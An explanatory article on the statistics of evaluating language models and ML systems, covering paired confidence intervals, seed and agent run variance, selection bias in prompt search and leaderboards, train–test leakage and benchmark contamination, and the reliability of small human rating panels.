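The standard error is 2.1 points for the new pipeline, which scored 78% on 400 questions, and 2.2 points for the old one, which scored 74%. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the gain is 4.0 ± 5.9 points, and the old pipeline could still be the better one.

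That calculation throws information away, because both pipelines answered the same questions. If a question is hard for both, it lowers both scores and tells us nothing about which pipeline is better. A paired comparison uses the difference d on each question, which is 1 if only the new pipeline is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. With d̄ as the average difference,

paired standard error = √(Σ(d − d̄)² / (n − 1)) / √n

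Suppose the team finds in its logs 40 questions that only the new pipeline got right, 24 that only the old one got right, and 336 on which both had the same result. The gain is 4.0 points with a paired standard error of 2.0, so the interval, 4.0 ± 3.9, just excludes zero.

Readers of the example paper can't do this calculation because the team published only the two percentages. They can instead use the ordinary standard error of one model's score as an estimate. Wang found that this was usually close to the paired standard error of the difference, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In this example, the estimate is 2.1 points instead of 2.0. Wang checked the shortcut only on tests with right or wrong answers, and there are exceptions.

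An exact test uses only the 64 questions on which the pipelines differed. If the pipelines were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24 would occur about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). At the usual 5% threshold, the gain is significant by the interval but not by the exact test. Both calculations describe the same rather weak evidence, so their disagreement is a poor basis for a conclusion.

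### The dispute over small test sets

The two calculations disagree because the interval relies on the normal approximation. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, more or less regardless of how the individual results are distributed. Miller recommends standard errors based on this theorem for tests with many questions, and thinks simulation methods such as bootstrapping (repeatedly drawing new samples from the data) are unnecessary in ordinary cases.

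Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer tests are too small for intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), because specialists have to write and check every question. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often the 95% interval contained it. With 100 questions, the intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%. The intervals were less reliable on smaller tests.

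The approximation fails most obviously for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and is included in standard statistics software, runs from 84% to 100% for the same result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for single scores, along with simple Bayesian intervals, which are calculated by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and then updating on the results.

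The choice of interval barely matters for the insurance paper. The normal interval for the new pipeline's 78% runs from 73.9% to 82.1%, and the Wilson interval from 73.7% to 81.8%. The two sides also disagree less than the second paper's title suggests. Miller asks for a large number of questions, Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands, and Wang accepts it above about 100. The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, and the simulated models' accuracies were spread evenly across that range, so the loss would usually be smaller for a model near the middle. Still, the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend are the better default because they are about as easy to use, work at least as well on large tests, and spare researchers from deciding how large a test must be.

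The insurance team's questions may not be independent, which is a bigger problem for its interval. If the 400 questions cover only 40 policies, a pipeline that misreads one policy may get several answers wrong at once. Miller's clustered standard errors account for such groups. On a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the adjustment tripled the standard error of a real model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, but on another test it added only about a tenth. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted intervals are too narrow when there are few groups. Even an increase in the standard error far smaller than a tripling would make the insurance team's paired interval include zero, and the team's paper doesn't give the number of policies.

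### More runs or more questions

None of these intervals includes the training seed, because the team trained each system once. Suppose that retraining with a new seed shifts each pipeline's accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, on top of the randomness in sampling answers. The variances add, so the standard error of the difference becomes

√(1.99² + 1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.9 points

and the gain is 4.0 ± 5.7. With five seeds for each pipeline, the seed variance falls to a fifth, and the margin to about ± 4.3.

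| Seeds per pipeline | Questions | Margin on the 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ± 5.7 |
| 5 | 400 | ± 4.3 |
| 1 | 1,600 | ± 4.6 |
| 5 | 1,600 | ± 2.7 |

Adding questions reduces the data noise but not the seed noise, so with one seed each, no number of questions would bring the margin below ± 4.2. Adding seeds reduces only the seed noise. A team that keeps retraining will eventually have a precise estimate of how its system does on those 400 questions, but the uncertainty about other questions will remain.

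The table slightly understates how much extra runs help, because it treats the whole paired standard error of 1.99 points as data noise. Some of that error comes from randomness in the answers, which extra runs also average out. If this randomness made up half of the variance, five seeds would bring the margin to ± 3.5 points.

Wang's measurements suggest that half may be too low. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cancel out. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant, and by 8 points for a paired one. Averaging many answers per question reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Sampling several answers to each question can therefore help more than enlarging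 the test set, and it usually costs much less.

Averaging several answers per question removes only part of the variance in a model's score. Miller works out a case in which question difficulty is evenly spread. In that case, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest is data noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, an agent test with fewer than 100 tasks, because its confidence intervals are based on repeated runs alone.

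### Seeds and the reasoning benchmarks

Most of the gains from extra reinforcement learning on a small DeepSeek model disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated them. Much of their work involved separating real effects from noise. They first ran nine models with 20 seeds each. On AIME 2024, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, a model's score varied by up to 15 points between seeds, and on a similar 40-problem test it varied by up to 13. Averages stabilized at about ten runs, which the researchers recommend as a minimum for tests this small.

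They then compared the published models on one type of rented machine, using ten seeds for the smallest tests and three for the others. The figures below are average scores in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
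| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The averages for Open-RS2 and its starting point are less than three points apart, but with spreads this wide, one run of each would show a gain of ten points or more about one time in five. The large gains reported by the Open-RS developers are more likely to come from differences in set-up than from seed noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per problem for the original results, which should have removed most of that noise.

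DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points on the 2024 problems is over three times its standard error of 2.6. Its gain was 8.0 points on the 2025 problems, a fresh set of 30 that provides a rough check on data noise. FastCuRL's gain shrank from 7.6 points on the 2024 problems to 4.7 on the 2025 problems, which the researchers interpret as a sign of overfitting to the older test.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, produced more reliable gains. OpenThinker, which was trained on solutions from a larger model, scored 30.5% on the 2024 problems, compared with 12.3% before that training, and 26.0% on the 2025 problems, compared with 7.3%. Gains of about 18 points would remain under almost any choice of seed.

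These seeds affect only how a finished model samples its answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their results apply to the particular models that developers released. Training another model with DeepScaleR's method might produce a smaller or larger gain.

### Agents

Small differences have more room to grow in agents, because an agent may take dozens of steps and each depends on the ones before it. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models inside two different agent programs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, at two temperature settings. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

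That gap is larger than two runs would usually show, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest of ten runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about two points, which is still as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one case at temperature zero, two attempts to change a web framework were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

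Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, when runs have a standard deviation of σ, the usual approximation is

runs per system ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team needs nine runs of each system to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. These counts account only for run-to-run noise on the same 500 problems, so a team that wants to generalise to other software also has to consider data noise.

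In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen, using AUC (the chance that the program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one). With so many flights, the standard error of a score was only about 0.0005. Re-running a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002 at most. Almost all of the variation in scores therefore came from differences in what the agents did.

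Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reliable comparisons between the agents would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each. The cost of repeated runs is often manageable for tasks like this one. They estimate that a run with the same model costs $0.08 through one agent and $1.86 through another, so 113 runs would cost about $9 or $210.

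The study covered only one task, and results on other tasks may vary less between runs. The variation can also be useful. Making three attempts, discarding any that broke the rules and keeping the one that scored best on separate evaluation data raised the typical score by 0.0081. A company that only needs a good program can do this without knowing which agent is better. But reporting the best run as if it were typical overstates an agent's usual performance.

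Averages can also hide differences in reliability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task that each model attempted three times. Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen did not reach it consistently. A third model, Doubao, was consistent but performed poorly, scoring 0.10 on every attempt.

### How many papers report variance

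*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers that tested language models on screening abstracts for systematic reviews. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, and its writers first have to check thousands of abstracts for relevance. Of the 29 papers, seven gave a confidence interval, standard error or standard deviation for their results, and only two looked at whether a model gave consistent output.

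Some of the other 22 papers were not at fault for leaving out uncertainty. Madeyski and colleagues point out that when a model screens every abstract in an existing review, the researchers have tested the whole population, not a sample. There is no sampling error within that review, so a confidence interval for it would be meaningless. Five of the seven papers that did report uncertainty had worked with samples.

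That exemption doesn't apply when a librarian wants to know how the model will do on the next review. The finished review is then only a sample, and a test on one or two reviews gives little idea of how much performance varies between them. The exemption also covers only data noise. The model might still exclude different abstracts in a second run, so the count of two is the more worrying number. The 29 papers came from two earlier reviews and informal searches, mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and can't represent applied papers in general.

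### When one run is enough

One run can be enough when the effect is very large. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a ten-point difference between agents needs only one run of each at the 5% level, even with the largest run-to-run variation they observed. The insurance team, with one seed per pipeline and a margin of ± 5.7, could have been fairly confident in a gain of eight or ten points. The test set still has to be large enough, because ten points on a 30-question test is a difference of only three questions.

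Training can also take too much compute to repeat. A group that has spent months of computing time on one model can't reasonably train four more to satisfy a reviewer. It can still sample several answers per question and calculate a paired confidence interval, which take little compute by comparison. This can show that its model beats another, but a single training run provides no estimate of how reliably the training method would produce that result again.

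A third justification is that someone has already measured the variance and found it to be low. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one mid-range model five times and got an average score of 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. If other systems are equally steady, single runs of two of them would differ by more than 2.6 points by chance only about 5% of the time. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.7. Individual results also varied despite the stable average. Of 32 test situations, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16.

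None of these excuses applies to the insurance team, which reported a small gain and never measured the variance. Running the 400 questions five more times would have produced 2,000 more answers from each pipeline, and would probably have been less work than collecting the questions.

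## Choosing which result to report, and test data that leaks

Noise in a single run is as likely to lower the insurance team's score as to raise it. But when the team picks among several results, it will tend to pick one that noise has raised.

### The best of ten

Suppose the team tries ten prompts on its 400 test questions. The prompts are equally good, and their scores differ only through noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Any one score has a 93.3% chance of falling less than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about a half. In half of such searches, therefore, the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The mean of the best score is slightly higher still, at 1.54 standard deviations:

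expected inflation = 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points

If the new pipeline's 78% was the best of ten such scores, its real accuracy is probably nearer 75.7%, which would erase more than half of its four-point lead. If the team had searched just as hard for a good prompt for the old pipeline, both scores would be too high and the errors would roughly cancel.

The multiplier rises quickly at first and then slowly, from 0.56 for two attempts to 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and about 2.5 for a hundred, so a team can mislead itself without a very large search.

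Real prompts also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two effects. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the noise has one of e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average is

s² / (s² + e²)

When s and e are both 1.5 points, the best of ten prompts leads the average by 3.3 points, and half of that lead is real. Trying ten prompts was therefore worthwhile, but it would be a mistake to report the score the team used to choose among them.

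Teams can make the same mistake with seeds, metrics and datasets. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of such choices on 2,047 tabular datasets, without language models. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average. In a second experiment, the gain was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which makes no random choices, so the gain depends heavily on the method. Switching metrics changed the ranking of models on 31% of the datasets.

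Leaving out failures can inflate a result as much as any of these. If the new pipeline timed out on 12 questions and the team blamed the model's provider, it might drop those questions and report 312 out of 388, or 80.4%. The team may be sincere, but a customer whose question times out still gets no answer.

### How much prompt search inflates a score

Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions, which it reused every round. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. For two published prompt optimizers, the measured gains were also too high with 16 questions, by up to 26 points for one and 7 for the other.

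Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, report smaller effects from a larger pool of mathematics and law questions. Across eleven open models, the winning prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. That probably overstates the inflation, because their reference weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally, so some of the excess is the real advantage of a better prompt. They also repeatedly split the questions in half, choosing a prompt on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score exceeded the resulting estimate by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

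Even so, an error of that size can reverse a decision. In one mathematics comparison, GLM-4 scored 25.5% with its default prompt and 25.7% with the best prompt from the search. When Zhang and colleagues chose prompts on one half of the data and scored them on the other, the searched prompts averaged 24.8%, below the default score.

The remedy is to choose on one set of questions, called the validation set, and report the score on another. The insurance team could use 200 questions for each. Luck on the first 200 doesn't carry over to the second 200, so the winner's expected score there is its real accuracy, and the 2.3-point bias disappears. The score is less precise, though, because halving the test set raises the standard error from 2.1 to 2.9 points. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about six points.

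The separation also ends if the team dislikes its score on the second set, changes the prompt and tests again, because the team is then using that set to choose the prompt too.

### Choosing among 27 chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a public website that shows visitors two anonymous chatbot answers, asks which is better and turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions there, but the site published a rating only for the version they released. Singh and colleagues linked Meta to 27 unreleased versions tested shortly before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained to the site about its own treatment.

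They tested the effect of multiple submissions by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. Their simulations produced bigger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

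Arena, which runs the site, replied that the researchers had picked the spread in their simulation arbitrarily and that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped. By its own analysis, testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the excess fades as visitors cast new votes.

The best-of-many calculation mostly supports Arena on the size of the effect. The copies' intervals were about ± 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies noise of about five points, which is plausible with more votes. Luck alone seems unlikely to produce a gain of 100 points.

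But most companies submit versions that really differ, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, because it helps companies find their best model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's reply didn't address the main issue, which was that companies could submit dozens of models and hide all the scores but one. A company with 27 attempts can then outrank a company that made one attempt, even if the second company's models are better on average. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. The new votes correct for luck, but the other ratings remain unpublished, and Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every one.

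A leaderboard can overstate its leader even if every company submits only one model, because ranking models by noisy scores favors those that got lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks from a benchmark and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the two leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks private wouldn't help, since the error comes from the limited number of tasks.

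### Estimating what nobody published

Selection continues after a team has finished its paper, because teams with disappointing scores are less likely to publish. Larger datasets should produce more accurate models, yet in published work on diagnosing brain disorders, studies with more patients tend to report lower accuracy. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, built a model to explain this pattern and correct for it. They describe the accuracy that a team measures with n patients as

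measured accuracy = A + αnᵝ + noise

Here A is the accuracy that the field would reach with unlimited data. Both α and β are negative, so the second term is a penalty that shrinks as n grows. The noise has a mean of ζ/√n, which represents overfitting to the test set, and a standard deviation of c/√n. A team publishes only if its result exceeds a threshold, which falls as n grows.

One of their simulated settings (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45, c = 0.5) shows how the pattern arises. If teams with 100 patients publish only results above 80%, and teams with 1,000 patients publish only those above 75%, the average published accuracy falls from 83.6% to 78.8% with the larger sample, even though true accuracy rises from 74.3% to 77.3%.

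Saidi and colleagues run this in reverse. They take the lowest published accuracies at neighbouring sample sizes as the threshold, then look for the parameters that best reproduce the mean and variance of the published results. They compare their estimates of A for diagnosis from brain scans with later, larger studies.

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Later study | Patients and controls |
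|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism study's model has room for improvement, but it is just as possible that their correction was too small. Their method assumes that every team in a field follows the same learning curve on average, although teams use different scanners, patients and algorithms. It also assumes a sharp publication threshold and bell-shaped noise. If β is close to −0.5, the penalty for limited data and the overfitting term have the same form, so the data cannot separate them. The method is more useful for showing that a field's small studies are doubtful than for estimating the field's true accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

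### Leaks between training and test data

Setting questions aside for testing only helps if the system hasn't already learned from them. Data leakage occurs when test information reaches the system during training, tuning or prompting. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered evidence of it across the sciences in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). According to Roth, they published a count of 294 affected papers in 17 fields in 2023, and their running survey had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

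The most obvious leak is a duplicate or near-duplicate that appears in both the training and test data. A brain scan consists of many image slices, so shuffling the slices before splitting them puts the same patient in both sets. The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* cites an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy was 94% with shuffled slices and 66% when each patient's slices were kept in one set. The insurance team has a similar risk if it fine-tunes and tests on questions about the same 40 policies, unless it only claims to answer questions about those policies.

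Test data can also leak when a model's input contains the answer. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 92 studies that predicted events during a hospital stay from a public set of patient records. In 37 of them, the inputs included diagnosis codes that staff finalise only after discharge, despite a warning in the dataset's documentation. Ramadan and colleagues' own models, using only those codes, predicted death in hospital with an AUC of about 0.97. The most useful codes included brain death and palliative care, which a doctor can't use for an early warning. The review doesn't show how much the codes improved each of the 37 studies' results, and some codes record chronic conditions that doctors already knew about. The insurance pipeline would have the same flaw if its input included a claims handler's later note that the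 company had rejected the flood claim.

Careful researchers can also leak data while preparing it. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* re-examined an earlier model whose developers had apparently picked promising genes using all the patients, including those in the test set. Its own validation had contained the same mistake, which the team noticed only when a reviewer pointed it out.

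The damage from such mistakes varies widely. Roth found that rescaling the data before splitting it, which textbooks warn against, barely changed AUC. Replacing categories with their average outcome, calculated on all the data, is riskier. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), it raised AUC by 9.8 points on one dataset and had no effect on another, where the score was already nearly perfect. The number of papers with leakage therefore does not show how many results are false. The safe procedure is to split the data first and fit everything else on the training part.

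### Test questions that the model has already seen

An applied team can split its own data properly and still have a leak, because someone else trained the underlying model on web text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for direct evidence of such leaks in four open base models (models not further trained to follow instructions). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted how many other test questions the model reproduced in full, along with the reference answers.

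Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo, and 80% of the school word problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and under 1% of those in GSM8K. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

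Neither figure for ERNIE measures its true ability. The adjustment lowers its HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, though it could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them. The matching rule is also strict, so it misses paraphrases and anything the model learned but can't recite. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that test questions also reach training data through translations, teaching materials and blog posts, which a filter for exact copies won't catch.

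Agents also show signs of familiarity with hidden tests. One task asked for a four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges from the hidden test. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. A program judged these cases, and some rules may have been good guesses, but four exact ranges are hard to explain as guesses. An applied team that switches to a newer model could mistake gains from such familiarity for an improvement in its method.

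Researchers can also leak test data to a model's provider by evaluating the model on it. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 212 papers from ChatGPT's first year that ran OpenAI's models. In 90 of them, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms, unlike those of the API, allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. The reviewers estimated that these 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, assuming that a paper had used a whole dataset unless it stated otherwise. They had no evidence that OpenAI trained on the items. But a test question with an instruction attached is useful training material even without the answer, and a provider would struggle to identify and remove it.

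### What the remedies can fix

In a preregistration, a team publishes its test set, metric, exclusion rules and planned comparisons before it sees the results, so it can't choose them afterwards and will find it harder to hide failures. Hu and Tang preregistered their main study, then reported that larger selection sets had improved final accuracy on one task but not another, and that stricter rules for accepting a rewrite had not beaten the simple one. However, preregistration can't show whether the model has memorised the test, and a team can still preregister a weak baseline.

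Publishing the score of every configuration lets readers see whether 78% was typical or the best of ten, and estimate how much selecting the best score inflated the result. This works only if the team recorded every attempt, including informal ones made before the project had a plan. Readers also can't detect a leak from these scores if it raised all ten equally.

Testing on held-out data removes the bias from choosing which result to report, but if a benchmark has leaked, a randomly held-out half of it has leaked too. The insurance team could address both problems by freezing its pipeline, writing 200 new questions about policies it hadn't used before, and sending them only to a service that doesn't train on them. With only 200 questions, the margin of error on a four-point gain would be about ±5.5 points.

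## Small human evaluations and model judges

The insurance team's other evidence is its human evaluation, in which the majority of three raters preferred the new pipeline's answer in 29 of 50 pairs (58%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 44% to 71%). If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 21 would occur about a third of the time. The result is compatible with a real improvement, but it is weak evidence of one.

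A larger evaluation could. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For an 80% chance of telling a true preference p from an even split at the 5% level, a team needs about

pairs ≈ ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

If the true preference for the new pipeline is 58%, the team needs about 300 pairs to detect it reliably. With 50 pairs, the chance of detecting it is roughly 16%, and the team could count on detecting only a preference of about 70% or more. At a true preference of 58%, about one in ten repeats with 50 new pairs would favor the old pipeline.

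### Why 150 votes are not 150 observations

The three raters cast 150 votes, and a team that wanted a firmer result might be tempted to count them all. If 87 of the 150 votes (also 58%) went to the new pipeline, the interval would shrink to about 50% to 66%, right at the edge of significance. But when one answer is plainly better, all three raters tend to choose it, so the second and third votes mostly repeat the first. If r is the correlation between two raters' votes on the same pair, then m raters judging n pairs provide roughly

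effective observations = mn / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 150 votes are worth 75 independent ones. If the raters always agree, they are worth 50.

The formula also treats raters as interchangeable. If one of the three raters prefers long answers, that preference can affect all 50 of their votes, and adding more pairs won't average it out. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, differences between raters accounted for 15–45% of the variance in scores, while differences between the clinical scenarios accounted for at most 35%.

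A large number of ratings can come from a small number of test cases. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* reports 2,700 ratings of 900 answers, but all the answers respond to the same 50 questions about an oral cancer guideline. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians rated treatment advice for a single diabetes case. Their average rating gives a fair idea of what such clinicians think of the advice for that patient, but not of how well the system would advise other patients.

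### Details that papers leave out

To interpret "29 out of 50", a reader has to know how the team ran the evaluation, which papers often don't explain. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer texts. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 items. If those items were pairs, 170 would be enough to detect a preference of about 61%. None of the papers had used a power calculation to choose its sample size.

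Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details and found a median of seven. They counted a detail as reported if there was any information about it, so the real gaps are probably larger. The individual percentages are approximate because their coders agreed with the lead researchers on only 81% of yes-or-no questions in a check of five papers.

Readers need to know how the team picked the 50 pairs, because a team that picks them after reading the answers can choose flattering ones. They also need to know who the raters were. In 13% of the papers that described their raters, the raters were the papers' own authors, who may recognise their system's style. Only about half of all the papers included the instructions given to raters. If the insurance team asked only which answer was "better", raters might prefer a fluent answer that wrongly promises cover for a flooded cellar.

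Blinding means hiding from raters which system produced which answer. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 medical studies. Of these, 29% described blinded ratings, 14% used unblinded ratings and 56% did not report whether ratings were blinded. Without blinding, raters could prefer the new system 58% of the time entirely because they expect it to be better.

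The method of combining votes can also hide how the raters split. If all 29 wins were two-to-one decisions and all 21 losses were unanimous, the old pipeline would have received 92 of the 150 votes. Only about 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' sample explained how disagreements were resolved.

Agreement between raters would help to show which it was, but only 46% of the papers reported it, and the figure can mislead. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

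kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two raters agreed on 85% of answers, kappa would be only 0.17.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. They can calculate it for one rater or for the average of several, and the second figure is always higher as long as the raters agree at all. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

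kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, the reliability of accuracy ratings was 0.647 for one rater and 0.902 for the average of five. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the second may think that any one clinician would have given nearly the same scores. Clinicians in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) agreed far less about diabetes advice. The reliability of their overall ratings was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the average of three, and for clinical accuracy it was 0.087 for one rater. Low figures don't necessarily mean the raters were careless, because when all the answers are about equally good, raters have little real difference to agree on.

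### Panel sizes in health care

In medicine, the stakes are high and raters are expensive. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged the reliability of a model's answers. Of these, 22 used one or two raters, 25 used three to five, 21 used six or more, and three were unclear about the number. In 51 studies, every rater was a clinician from the same specialty. Five studies didn't define their criteria, and the same term could mean different things in different studies. "Usefulness", for example, could refer to relevance, completeness or clarity.

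Yang and colleagues excluded studies that focused on building or optimising systems, and nearly all the studies they kept tested ChatGPT, so their counts may not carry over to applied papers whose authors built their own systems. They also didn't report how many items were evaluated. An older review by Tam and colleagues found that most studies had people evaluate 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where mistakes can be most dangerous, had a median of two raters and 22 outputs. If a system made a serious error in one answer out of 20, about a third of samples of 22 would contain none.

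### Repeating human evaluations

The most direct test of a human evaluation is to repeat it with new raters, but this is rarely possible. *Non-repeatable experiments and non-reproducible results* (Belz, Thomson, Reiter and Mille, 2023) estimated that about 5% of human evaluations in language processing could be repeated from public information alone, a figure that *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) still cites. Another 2023 paper by Belz and others lists the obstacles in its title, "Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws".

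The ReproHum project set out to repeat some human evaluations, and partner labs around the world reported their results through an event called ReproNLP. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose repeatable studies with a balanced mix of designs. The original authors agreed to take part and supplied detailed information. To save resources, each lab repeated the ratings for only one quality on one dataset, and two labs were to repeat each experiment. The sample therefore favors well-documented work by cooperative authors, and typical evaluations might reproduce less well.

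In the first batch, the labs tried to match the originals in every detail. The organisers later gave this up as infeasible and argued that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences anyway.

In 2025, labs reported eight repeats of six experiments. Belz and colleagues measure how much the scores differ using a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the scores relative to their average, corrected for small samples. For two studies, this is almost exactly the difference between the scores as a percentage of their average. They call values up to about 10 good, values from about 10 to 30 medium, and higher values poor.

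| What raters judged | Raters (original, then repeats) | Variation | System pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7, 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | unknown, 120, 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions on children's stories | 5, 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether restyled sentences keep the meaning | 6, 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
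| Overall quality of summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
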